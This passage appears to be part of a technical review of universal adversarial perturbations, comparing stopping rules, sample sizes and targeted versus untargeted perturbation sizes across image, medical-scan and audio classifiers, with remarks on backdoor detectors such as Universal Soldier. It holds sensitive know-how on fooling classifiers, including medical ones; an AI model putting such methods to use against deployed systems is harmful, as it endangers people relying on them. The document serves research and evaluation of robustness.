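The threshold doesn't affect the updates to v, so it can't make v stronger than the cap allows. In the run on three images with a cap of 1.2, v fooled two of them after the first pass and never improved. Any threshold up to two thirds therefore gives the same v, and a higher one only makes the loop run forever.

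Running the algorithm with an unreachable threshold takes a lot of computing time. If v has stalled at a 60% fooling rate on 10,000 images, each further pass calls DeepFool for roughly 4,000 of them, which takes about 33 minutes at the half second per image that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured for CaffeNet. Practical programs therefore limit the number of passes. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox allows 20 by default and then returns the current v. For the untargeted attack, it also provides the fooling rate and a "converged" flag, which a user should check before treating v as a success.

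The last v is not always the best one. For example, the algorithm can end with a worse v on the same three-class classifier with an l2 cap of 1.1 and the images (0, 0) and (−3, 2), both labelled A. With DeepFool's 2% overshoot, the update for the first image sets v to (1.02, 0), which moves that image into B. The second image is nearest to C, so its update adds (0, 1.02). Projection then shortens v to about (0.78, 0.78), which fools neither image. Every later pass also ends with a fooling rate of zero, although (1.02, 0) was within the cap and fooled one of the two images. A program could avoid this by measuring the rate more often and keeping the best v so far, but none of the published loops does so.

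Lina Wang and colleagues saw a related effect on CIFAR-10. When they made the cap very small, the targeted success rate fluctuated far below the threshold, and the fluctuations grew as the cap shrank. The rate rose steadily as the cap increased from 0.08 to 0.15, then stayed level up to a cap of 0.5.

### The values in use

The published choices differ widely:

| Method | Stops at | Limit on passes | Images in X |
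|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 1 − δ, no value given | None in the published loop | 10,000 |
| Hirano and Takemoto, CIFAR-10 | 100% targeted success | 10 | 10,000 |
| Hirano and Takemoto, ImageNet | 100% targeted success | 5 | 40,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 − δ, no value given | None in the published loop | 10,000 |
| *Universal Soldier* | 60% targeted success | None in the published loop | 300, or 500 for ImageNet |
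| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, defaults | 80% | 20 | User's choice |

The results of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give some clues about the missing value of δ. Under the l∞ cap, the fooling rates on X were 80.8% for GoogLeNet, 78.5% for VGG-16 and 77.8% for VGG-19. If one threshold stopped every run, it was no higher than 77.8%. A threshold of 80% could explain GoogLeNet's rate, but then something else must have stopped the two VGG runs.

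The 2017 paper's text and pseudocode also differ on what happens when the fooling rate equals 1 − δ. In the text, the loop stops when the rate is at least 1 − δ, but in the pseudocode it continues while the rate is at most 1 − δ. If the attacker sets δ to zero, the pseudocode therefore continues even after v has fooled every image. Hirano and Takemoto avoid this by continuing only while the rate is below 100%.

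In the toolbox, a "delta" of 0.2 sets the stopping threshold at 80%. The documentation for the untargeted attack describes this parameter only as "desired accuracy", so a user could easily enter 0.8 and get a loop that stops at 20%.

The algorithm in *Universal Soldier* takes a desired error rate θ, set to 0.6 in the experiments, but the printed loop compares the measured error rate with an undefined symbol "e", which is presumably θ. "Error rate" must mean the share of images that receive the label t. If it meant the share that do not, it would start at about 90% for a ten-class network, already above 60%, and the loop would stop before the first update, with v still at zero.

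About a tenth of a balanced ten-class sample has the label t from the start, so to reach a threshold of 60%, v must move about 56% of the other images to t. This threshold is modest, but v is only a starting point that the detector's second stage refines.

The missing pass limit is a greater problem for *Universal Soldier* than for an attack, because a defender has to run the loop for every class. Most classes have no backdoor, and for these the 60% threshold may be unreachable within the cap on perturbation size, so the loop could run indefinitely.

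### Two attempts to repeat the 2017 results

Kühne and Tödtli (2020), in *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to reproduce the 2017 results and found that several settings, including the stopping point, were not documented well enough. They ran the loop for 20 passes on 10,000 images with an l∞ cap of 10. By then, the average rate over the last five passes typically varied by less than half a percentage point.

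| Network | Fooling rate, Kühne and Tödtli | Fooling rate, 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 90% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 82% | 79% |
| VGG-16 | 59% | 78% |
| VGG-19 | 54% | 78% |
| ResNet-152 | 73% | 84% |

Since the rates had levelled off, more passes would probably not have closed the gap. If Kühne and Tödtli had set a threshold of 78% for VGG-16, their loop might never have stopped. They suggest that the original GoogLeNet run may have used fewer passes, which would explain why their own run did better on that network.

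For the other four networks, the cause must be something else. The 2017 paper does not specify its weights, so they used publicly available ones. They also could not have DeepFool check all 1,000 classes for the nearest boundary, and they found that checking more classes usually raised the fooling rate. Their printed algorithm also rescales v to the cap after every update. If their program did this under the l∞ cap, where the 2017 loop clips instead, it used less of the permitted change.

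In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*, Radji (2022) set a threshold of 80%, which the loop never reached. He adapted the original code to attack VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, after retraining it to sort photographs into 20 classes. With an l2 cap of 2,000, the fooling rate on the 1,000 sample images reached only 56%.

Radji's explanation that the sample was too small is doubtful. If some v fools 80% of a large collection, it will also fool about 80% of 1,000 images drawn from it at random, so a small sample should make the threshold easier to reach, if anything. The evidence he cites from the 2017 paper concerns the fooling rate on new images, which does fall when X is small. The failure more likely comes from the cap, the network or too few passes. A pass makes at most one update per image, so a pass over 1,000 images allows a tenth as many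 updates as a pass over 10,000.

### How many images are enough

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set with a perturbation v computed from 500 images. Those images cover at most half of the 1,000 classes, so computing v does not require images from every class. The fooling rate was still less than half of the 78.9% reached with 10,000 images.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of sample size in more detail. For each size, they ran their targeted loop ten times with randomly chosen targets and averaged the success rates on validation images:

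| Images in X | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.37% | 81.79% |
| 300 | 92.45% | 89.16% |
| 500 | 95.09% | 93.32% |
| 1,000 | 98.67% | 96.34% |
| 3,000 | 99.79% | 96.63% |
| 9,000 | 99.94% | 99.26% |

They conclude that using more than about 1,000 images has no sizable effect. However, they switched off projection for this test, so v could grow without limit. A larger sample gives the loop more chances to lengthen v, and they do not report the norms. Some of the improvement from 69% to 99% may therefore come from larger perturbations rather than better ones.

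Another of their experiments suggests that more images continue to strengthen the attack. They computed perturbations from samples of 1,000 to 9,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured the network's accuracy on perturbed test images before any retraining. The columns for two targets, airplane and automobile, contain the same six values in shifted rows, which looks like a copying error. For the other eight targets, average accuracy fell from 22% with 1,000 images to 10% with 9,000. The 10% is close to the 10.34% they report for 10,000 images in their main experiment, so they probably used the cap here.

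A pass over a larger sample contains more updates, which complicates any such comparison. *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) avoids this by keeping the number of training steps fixed. Its attack pushes images from a source class into a target class and tries not to affect images of other classes. With fewer images per class, the attack moved fewer source-class images. It also disturbed fewer images of other classes, but the gap between the two rates narrowed, so the attack became less selective.

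The detector in *Universal Soldier* uses 300 images, which is about 30 per class on CIFAR-10 and MNIST but only seven per class on the traffic signs of GTSRB. The paper attributes the detector's errors on GTSRB to this small sample and suggests adding more data, but does not test whether that helps.

The trigger sizes partly support this explanation. On GTSRB, the triggers Universal Soldier reconstructed had an average l1 norm of 39.8 for clean networks and 11 to 12 for backdoored ones, a ratio of three or four. Neural Cleanse, which used the whole training set, had averages of 181 and 13 to 15, a ratio of 12 to 14. A trigger can be smaller if it only has to work on 300 images instead of the whole training set, so clean classes look easier to reach than they are, and an infected class stands out less. This could well explain why Universal Soldier missed five of the 30 backdoored networks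 and Neural Cleanse missed none.

The sample does not explain the false alarms as well, since Neural Cleanse raised just as many with all the training data.

### How accurate the measured rate is

Even a perfectly fair sample gives only an estimate of the true rate. If v is fixed and n images are drawn at random, a measured rate p has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

About 95% of the time, the true rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one. For the samples discussed here, this gives:

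| Measured rate | Images | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | ±5.5 points |
| 60% | 500 | ±4.3 points |
| 56% | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 80% | 10,000 | ±0.8 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. A margin of 5.5 points hardly affects a backdoor detector if the trigger for the infected class is a tenth the size of those for the other classes. It matters more when comparing two attacks, because a difference of three points on 300 images could easily be chance.

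The formula assumes that v does not depend on the images used to measure the fooling rate. This is false for the rate on X, because the loop computed v from X. In the uncapped run on three images, the loop lengthened v to about (1.51, 0), just enough to move the hardest image, (−0.5, 1), across the boundary, so the fooling rate on X is 100%. But a new image at (−0.6, 0.5) would move only to (0.91, 0.5) and keep the label A. In general, the loop makes v only as long as the images in X require, and some new images will need a longer v.

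The stopping rule adds a second bias, because it ends the loop the first time the measured rate reaches the threshold. Suppose the true rate of v is 57% and the threshold is 60%. On 300 fresh images, v would pass the test by luck about 15% of the time, and each pass through the loop is another chance for this to happen. With 10,000 images, the chance of such an error is practically zero.

The size of X strongly affects how much the fooling rate on X overstates the rate on new images. Radji's perturbation fooled 56% of the 1,000 images used to compute it but only about 40% of his whole validation set. That set had roughly 5,000 images, including the 1,000, so the rate on the remaining images must have been about 36%. The 20-point drop is far larger than the sampling error.

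With the 10,000 images that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used as X, the fooling rate was on average only 0.6 points lower on the validation images than on X. VGG-F's rate under the l2 cap was 1.1 points higher on the validation images, a gain that chance alone would rarely produce. This is possibly because X came from the networks' training images. A network is usually more confident about those, which makes their labels harder to change, so the comparison may understate how much the rate on X overestimates the rate on new images.

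Most of the papers discussed here report the rate on images outside X, but the rate that a program prints at the end of its loop may be the rate on X.

### Aiming for a chosen rate

Şen (2022), in his thesis *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Alternating Loss Functions*, points out that the 2017 stopping parameter has no direct effect on the optimisation. Strong attacks that train v on a shared loss tend to overshoot any chosen fooling rate and approach 100%, which makes v larger than the attacker needs. Şen instead fixes the rate and searches for the smallest v that reaches it.

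The method still adjusts v on batches of images, but it switches between two losses. If the rate is below the chosen value, the optimiser takes a step that makes the network misclassify more images. Otherwise, it takes a step that reduces the norm of v. Neural Cleanse similarly adjusts the weight on the mask size to keep the success rate above 99%.

Şen tested three ways of deciding which loss to use:

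- **Batch rate.** The optimiser looks only at the current batch.
- **Epoch rate, then batch rate.** It raises the misclassification rate for a whole pass at a time until a pass reaches the chosen value, and then switches according to the batch. If a later pass falls short, it goes back to the first mode.
- **Running rate.** It uses the rate over all the images seen so far in the current pass.

He computed each v from 10,000 ImageNet images over 20 passes, with a chosen rate of 95% and "peacock" as the target. The table gives the rate on the 50,000 validation images, followed by the l2 norm of v:

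| Network | Batch rate | Epoch rate, then batch rate | Running rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 93%, 9.1 | 98%, 14.1 | 95%, 11.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 93%, 9.1 | 98%, 14.4 | 95%, 11.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 91%, 9.6 | 98%, 15.7 | 95%, 13.0 |
| VGG-16 | 95%, 7.1 | 95%, 7.4 | 95%, 5.5 |
| Vision transformer | 91%, 10.4 | 98%, 17.6 | 95%, 11.8 |

Using the running rate produced the chosen rate on all five networks, with norms 17% to 33% smaller than the second method's.

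Sampling error probably explains why the batch rate falls short. A batch has 32 images, so it reaches 95% only if the network mislabels at least 31 of them. When the true rate is 91%, about a fifth of batches still reach 95% by chance, and each time the optimiser shrinks v even though v is already too weak. The running rate averages out most of this noise, because by the end of a pass it covers 10,000 images, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points.

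The method works less well for the l∞ norm. The first two variants reached 100% on every network. The running rate gave 95% or 96% on the four convolutional networks but 100% on the transformer. Şen attributes the instability to the fact that a small increase in the l∞ norm allows a large total change. Another likely reason is that the l∞ norm depends only on the largest change in v, so a step that reduces the norm affects one or a few of v's 150,528 values.

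The pseudocode counts incorrect predictions, even though the attack has a target. The 95% is therefore the share of images that the network mislabels, including those it gets wrong without any perturbation. The table does not show how many of the mislabeled images were labeled "peacock".

Small differences in norm are not reliable either. The thesis reports results for the running-rate method a second time, as a baseline for another experiment. The rates under the l2 norm were again 95%, but the norm of v was 7.2 instead of 5.5 for VGG-16 and 10.1 instead of 13.0 for GoogLeNet. Running the method several times and keeping the smallest v that reaches the chosen rate is therefore better than relying on a single run.

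## How much larger a targeted perturbation has to be

Making a model output one chosen label is harder than making it output any wrong label, so a targeted perturbation ought to be larger for the same rate of success. It is hard to measure how much larger, because the fooling rate and the targeted success rate count different images.

### Why choosing the target cannot help

A single image never needs a larger change for an untargeted attack than for a targeted one. For a universal perturbation, the same rule has to allow for the images that are in t from the start. If F(v) is the fooling rate of v, S(v) its targeted success rate and s the share of images already in t, then

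F(v) ≥ S(v) − s.

This holds for every v, including the one with the highest targeted success rate under a cap ξ. The best untargeted perturbation under the same cap has a fooling rate at least as high as that v's, so the best fooling rate is at least the best targeted success rate minus s. On ImageNet, s is about 0.1% and hardly matters. With ten equally common classes, s is 10%, so a targeted success rate of 80% guarantees that some perturbation under the same cap has a fooling rate of at least 70%.

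When there are few classes, the correction can make the targeted attack look easier than the untargeted one. A perturbation that makes the network classify every image as t has a targeted success rate of 100%, but its fooling rate is 75% if there are four equally common classes and 50% if there are two.

With two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are identical for a single image, but not for a universal perturbation. A linear classifier with two classes has one score gap, and v changes this gap by the same amount for every image. Pushing the images of class A into B also pushes the images of B deeper into B, so v cannot fool the classifier on more images than the larger class contains. A universal perturbation can exceed this limit only if the same v moves the network's score gap in opposite directions for different images.

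### The price of each class in the three-image example

The classifier from the earlier example has scores A = 0, B = x₁ − 1 and C = x₂ − 3, and it labels the images (0, 0), (0.2, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1) as A. Ignoring the tiny overshoot, the untargeted loop moved all three to B with v = (1.5, 0). No shorter vector changes all three labels, because (−0.5, 1) is 1.5 from the B region and 2 from the C region.

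Sending all three to C takes v = (0, 3), which is twice as long. The image (0, 0) starts 3 units below the boundary between A and C, and moving it along x₁ does nothing to close that gap. The smallest norm depends on how many of the three images have to move:

| Images moved | Any wrong label | Label B | Label C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Two | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Three | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

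A targeted perturbation toward B doesn't have to be larger than an untargeted one, while one toward C has to be 2 to 2.5 times as large. The ratio of targeted to untargeted size therefore depends on the target and the success rate, even for one classifier and one sample.

For any linear classifier, x + v has the label t if t outscores every other class k. That gives one inequality for each class and each image:

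(w_t − w_k) · v ≥ f_k(x) − f_t(x).

The left side is the same for every image, so for each k only the largest gap, G_k, matters. The length of v must therefore be at least the largest value of G_k / ‖w_t − w_k‖ over all k. For target C, the value is 3 against A and 2/√2, or about 1.4, against B. The vector (0, 3) has length 3 and satisfies both inequalities, so it is the shortest v. In other cases, no vector whose length equals the largest value satisfies every inequality, so v must be longer.

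An untargeted perturbation is much less constrained than a targeted one, because it only needs some class to overtake each image's current label, and that class can differ between images.

The targeted problem is harder to satisfy but easier to search. The vectors that meet all its inequalities form a convex region, so standard quadratic programming finds the shortest one exactly. The vectors that solve the untargeted problem form many such regions, one for each way of assigning wrong labels to the images, and a greedy loop can end up in one whose shortest vector is longer than necessary. An untargeted loop can therefore miss a perturbation that a targeted loop would have found.

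A linear classifier can also have a target class t for which making the perturbation v larger does not help. If the weights of t are a weighted average of the other classes' weights, then as v grows in any direction, the score of some other class rises at least as fast as the score of t.

### The published numbers for VGG-16 and VGG-19

Two of the networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked in 2017 appear again in the ImageNet experiments of Hirano and Takemoto. Both teams capped the l2 norm, and both measured success on images outside the sample:

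| Goal | Cap, share of average image norm | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 4% | 90.3% | 84.5% |
| Golf ball | 6% | 57.6% | 55.2% |
| Golf ball | 8% | 80.6% | 80.1% |
| Stone wall | 6% | 46.7% | 48.1% |
| Stone wall | 8% | 74.5% | 72.9% |
| Broccoli | 6% | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Broccoli | 8% | 59.5% | 59.4% |

No target reaches the untargeted rate, even at twice the norm. If success kept rising as fast as it does between norms of 6% and 8%, the targeted perturbations would match the 2017 rates at norms of 8.4% to 10%, or 2.1 to 2.5 times the untargeted cap. Success curves usually flatten as they approach 100%, so on these figures the ratio is probably higher.

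But the two experiments differ in ways that make the ratio unreliable:

- **The search.** Hirano and Takemoto's loop discards every step that misses the target and stops after five passes. Its perturbations are probably further from the best possible than those of the 2017 loop, which exaggerates the ratio.
- **The sample.** The 2017 sample had 10,000 training images, and the other had 40,000 validation images.
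- **The networks.** The two teams may have used different trained copies. Kühne and Tödtli's rerun of the 2017 method fell about 20 points short on these two networks, and an uncertainty of that size in the baseline is as large as several of the gaps in the table.
- **The targets.** Three classes are a tiny sample of 1,000. Three random picks miss the easiest tenth of the classes 73% of the time.

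The success measures also differ, but with 1,000 classes this changes the comparison by only about 0.1 points.

### Medical images

Studies that run both kinds of attack on the same networks give better evidence. In their 2021 paper, Hirano and colleagues fine-tuned seven ImageNet networks on each of three sets of medical images. They computed both kinds of perturbation from the training images with the same one-step gradient method and step size, using at most 15 passes.

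Only the set of retina scans has the same cap for targeted and untargeted perturbations, an l2 norm of 6% of the average image norm. The scans fall into four equally common classes. The targets were "CNV", a growth of abnormal blood vessels, and "normal". The last column applies the inequality with s equal to the share of images labelled CNV under a random vector (24% to 25%).

| Network | Untargeted fooling rate | Success, target "CNV" | Success, target "normal" | Fooling rate implied by the CNV result |
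|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 70.2% | 95.9% | 84.1% | 71.1% |
| VGG16 | 72.4% | 97.7% | 32.4% | 72.8% |
| VGG19 | 72.8% | 97.5% | 41.2% | 72.6% |
| ResNet50 | 71.2% | 98.5% | 84.9% | 74.0% |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 69.6% | 96.2% | 84.5% | 71.5% |
| DenseNet 121 | 68.8% | 88.1% | 41.8% | 63.4% |
| DenseNet 169 | 50.3% | 92.7% | 41.7% | 68.5% |

On five of the seven networks, the perturbation aimed at CNV fools the network at least as often as the untargeted one. On DenseNet 169 the difference is 18 points, far more than chance could produce with 3,360 test images. The best untargeted perturbation within the cap must therefore fool this network on at least about 68% of images, and the untargeted loop did not find it. The steps of an untargeted loop can push different images toward different classes and partly cancel, whereas targeted steps all push toward the same class.

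Most of the untargeted rates are close to 75%, the limit for a perturbation that sends every input to one of four equal classes, so the untargeted algorithm in effect targets a single class that nobody chose in advance. Under an l∞ cap, also 6%, the untargeted rates lie between 72.3% and 74.9% on all seven networks.

The difficulty of moving images into "normal" varies widely between networks. On three of them, the perturbation moved about 79% of the other images into "normal". On the two VGGs and the two DenseNets, it moved only 9% to 22%, although a perturbation aimed at CNV under the same size cap moved at least 84% of the other images there. It may be easier for one fixed pattern to add signs of disease to every scan than to erase signs that look different in each patient. If so, this does not hold for the chest X-rays, where "normal" and "pneumonia" were about equally easy targets.

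For the other two sets, Hirano and colleagues allowed untargeted perturbations an l2 norm of 4% but targeted ones only 2%. On chest X-rays, which had two equally common classes, the smaller targeted perturbations succeeded on 92% to 98% of images. The larger untargeted ones fooled the two VGGs on only about 50% of images, because they made these networks assign nearly every image to one class. They fooled the other networks on 68% to 82%. A rate above 50% requires changing predictions in both directions, so on these networks the same v raised the pneumonia score relative to "normal" for some X-rays and lowered it for others.

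About two thirds of the skin images show ordinary moles. Making the network label every image "mole" would therefore fool it on at most a third of them, while making it label every image actinic keratosis or dermatofibroma, two rare classes, could fool it on 97% to 99%. Those were the dominant labels on Inception V3, and Hirano and colleagues suggest this is because they are rare. The targeted success rate of 93.3% for "mole" on the same network is modest, since a random vector already gives 65.6%.

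Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, repeated both attacks on three of these architectures, with the same caps for both: 4% for skin and X-ray images and 8% for retina scans. They computed the perturbations from 100,000 ordinary photographs. Most targeted perturbations succeeded on more than 90% of images. On the ResNet50 for retina scans, however, the CNV target reached only 35% to 50%, although an untargeted perturbation fooled that network on 60% to 70%. In 2021, a perturbation computed from medical images had reached 98.5% for the same target and architecture at a smaller relative cap, though in the l2 norm rather than the l∞ norm. A target that needs only a small perturbation when the attacker has suitable images can thus need a larger one without them.

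### Audio

Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, attacked five networks that sort recordings into ten kinds of city sound and one that recognises 32 kinds of speech command. They measured the size of v by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the recording's root mean square divided by that of v. A higher ratio means a quieter perturbation, and each additional 6 decibels (dB) halves the size of v.

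The paper's main method trains v on a single loss for all recordings, which combines the loudness of v with a penalty for each recording on which the attack does not yet succeed. The targeted columns give averages over the possible targets.

| Network | Targeted success | Ratio | Untargeted fooling rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D CNN Rand | 85.4% | 23.5 dB | 87.6% | 20.4 dB |
| 1D CNN Gamma | 88.8% | 22.8 dB | 85.8% | 20.6 dB |
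| ENVnet-V2 | 87.7% | 21.8 dB | 83.1% | 18.7 dB |
| SincNet | 97.1% | 30.4 dB | 91.9% | 30.0 dB |
| SincNet+VGG19 | 89.8% | 26.7 dB | 86.5% | 23.6 dB |
| Speech commands | 85.0% | 26.7 dB | 87.5% | 26.7 dB |

On the five city-sound networks, the targeted perturbations are quieter than the untargeted ones, by up to 3.2 dB (a factor of 1.4), and on four networks they also succeed more often. Taken at face value, this would mean that choosing a target helps the attack.

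The settings explain much of it. Abdoli and colleagues set the untargeted attack to push each recording until the wrong class led by a margin of 40, but the targeted attack only until t led by 10. A larger margin requires a louder perturbation. Both attacks also aimed to succeed on 90% of the sample. If ten classes are equally common, a perturbation that sends every recording to one class fools the network on exactly 90% of them, so the untargeted attack had to come close to the maximum possible with a single destination class. The targeted attack could stop while a tenth of the recordings were still not classified as t.

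Two of the experiments compare targeted and untargeted perturbations under more similar conditions. For speech commands, both kinds were projected to the same l2 cap, and at the same loudness the untargeted one succeeded slightly more often. In another test on 1D CNN Gamma, v was computed from a single recording, with the same margin, penalty weight and 19 steps for both kinds. Average success was 69.8% untargeted and 60.2% targeted. Since about a tenth of recordings are in t to begin with, the targeted perturbation moved roughly 56% of the rest. It was also 1.2 dB quieter, so a small part of the difference may be due to size.

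Abdoli and colleagues ran the image-by-image loop with an l∞ cap of 0.2 for untargeted attacks and 0.12 for targeted ones, using an inner attack that works for both. Despite the smaller cap, the targeted attack had a higher success rate on new recordings for all five city-sound networks. On 1D CNN Rand, the untargeted perturbation succeeded on 91.1% of the sample but only 41.2% of new recordings, while the targeted one succeeded on 92.6% and 67.2%. Steps towards whichever class is nearest seem to depend more on the particular recordings than steps towards one shared class.

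Because the shared-loss method does not fix the size of v, it also shows how large a perturbation each target needs. On SincNet, a perturbation that caused 94.1% of recordings to be labelled "air conditioner" had a ratio of 33.3 dB. For "car horn", the rate was 99.0% and the ratio 25.6 dB, so v was about 2.4 times as large. The higher success rate accounts for some of the difference, but "siren" reached 97.8% at 32.7 dB. On 1D CNN Gamma, "air conditioner" needed the loudest perturbation of all ten targets. The size a target needs therefore depends on the network as well as the class.

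### Networks the attacker cannot see

Requiring a chosen label seems to reduce success most when the attacker has to compute v on a substitute network. Averaged over all 20 pairs of networks that classify city sounds, Abdoli and colleagues' untargeted shared-loss perturbations fooled the other network on 37% of recordings. Their targeted ones produced the chosen label on 13%, barely above the 10% expected without an attack. The image-by-image loop gave about 27% for both untargeted and targeted perturbations.

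Recent work on images has improved targeted transfer, but with larger caps. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) computes universal targeted perturbations on CLIP, a model of images and captions, and applies them to ImageNet classifiers. Under an l∞ cap of 16, its stricter setting, they produced the chosen label on 49.4% of images for a MobileNet and 32.9% for a ShuffleNet. In 2017, an untargeted perturbation computed on VGG-19 with a cap of 10 fooled the five other networks on 53.6% to 73.5% of images. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but targeted perturbations apparently still succeed less often on unseen networks, even with a cap 1.6 times as large.

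### Caps on a common scale

Lina Wang and colleagues cap the perturbation at 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for MNIST. They state that MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so 0.8 corresponds to 204 on a scale of 0 to 255. They describe CIFAR-10 pixels as running from 0 to 255 and mention no rescaling, but a cap of 0.1 on that scale would be less than one step of brightness, and rounding the pixel values in an image file would erase the perturbation. The network's inputs probably span a range of 1, which would make the cap about 25 out of 255.

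That is 2.5 times the 2017 cap for ImageNet and three times the cap of 8 that Shafahi and colleagues used for untargeted perturbations on CIFAR-10. The cap of 0.15 at which Wang and colleagues' success rate levelled off would be 38 out of 255.

Wang and colleagues' cap was generous, and their perturbations may not have needed all of it, so it doesn't show how much larger a targeted perturbation has to be. A change of 25 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the most their cap allowed, has an l2 norm of about 1,400, or 19% of the average image norm. Hirano and Takemoto exceeded 80% targeted success on better CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations at 5% of the average norm.

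### How far a better optimiser closes the gap

Zhang and colleagues made the closest thing to a matched comparison on ImageNet, using the same cap of 10 and the same kind of optimiser for both attacks. Their targeted success rates were lower than their untargeted fooling rates by 19 points on VGG-16, 24 on ResNet-152 and 29 on GoogLeNet. The choice of targeted attack can make a larger difference. On GoogLeNet, the best and worst of the targeted attacks that Sun and colleagues compared were 36 points apart.

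Zhang and colleagues' targeted results look much better when compared with the 2017 loop. On VGG-16, they were only three points below the loop's fooling rate under the same l∞ cap, so by 2020 an attacker could choose the label on that network and succeed nearly as often as the loop did with any label. On GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, the targeted averages were 18 to 19 points below the loop's rates.

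Part of Hirano and Takemoto's gap also seems to come from their search. At their image size, a perturbation that changes no value by more than 10 has an l2 norm of at most 3,880, so their cap of 4,000 allows every perturbation that Zhang and colleagues could have found. Yet Hirano and Takemoto's loop averaged 71.5% success on VGG-16 and 70.8% on VGG-19, slightly below the 75.0% and 71.6% of Zhang and colleagues. The targets were different, so the shortfall is weak evidence, but it does suggest that a cap of 8% leaves room for more success than Hirano and Takemoto's table shows.

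The choice of examples can also make a method look more effective than it is on average. The generator in *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* reached 74.7% for "hen" and 76.8% for "soccer ball", the two targets the paper illustrates, but averaged 66.6% over ten random classes.

Better optimisers raise both the targeted and untargeted success rates, but the untargeted rate approaches 100% first. The gap between the rates can therefore shrink even if the ratio of perturbation sizes does not. In the three-image example, both rates are 100% under a cap of 3, but targeting C takes a perturbation of size 3, while an untargeted attack takes one of 1.5. Measuring the ratio directly would require fixing the success rate and searching for the smallest v that reaches it, once without a target and once for each of many targets. Şen's method comes close, but his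 thesis tried only the target "peacock" and counted every mislabelled image as a success.

### Why a dominant label should be the cheapest target

If an untargeted perturbation v sends a share D of images to one class m, then v is already a targeted perturbation for m with success rate D, without being made any larger. With the VGG-16 perturbation of Ye and colleagues, an attacker whose target is "brain coral" has a success rate only about five percentage points lower than that of the untargeted attack. On AlexNet, the new labels were more spread out, so we can guarantee only a much lower targeted success rate this way.

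Park and colleagues also observe that untargeted perturbations mostly push images towards one common target, and they therefore expect targeted and untargeted perturbations to share their properties.

The linear case suggests why an untargeted loop would end up at a class that a small perturbation can reach. DeepFool picks the class with the smallest score gap relative to its steepness, and this ratio also determines how long a targeted v has to be. In the early steps, DeepFool tends to pick a class that is near for most images, and once v points towards that class, the remaining images are even nearer to it. On a backdoored network, the planted class is near for most images by design.

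The argument gives an upper bound on the perturbation size needed to target the dominant label, but it doesn't prove that every other class needs a larger one. The loop is greedy, so a different order of images may lead to another class. Rare classes have an advantage in an untargeted attack because fewer images start in them, as with the skin images, but this advantage doesn't indicate how large a perturbation is needed to target them. Several classes can also be reachable with small perturbations, as Vadillo and colleagues' audio experiments suggest.

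The medical results are also mixed. Minagi and colleagues' untargeted perturbations, computed from photographs, sent most retina scans to CNV on VGG16, where the CNV target succeeded on almost 100% of images. On ResNet50, the dominant label was drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the CNV target did badly. CNV was not dominant on Inception V3 either, but it was still an easy target there. In the 2021 study, untargeted perturbations on ResNet50 sent most scans to diabetic swelling of the retina, yet a perturbation aimed at CNV succeeded on 98.5% of scans. Neither study targeted the swelling or the drusen, so it is unknown whether those labels would have been even easier targets.
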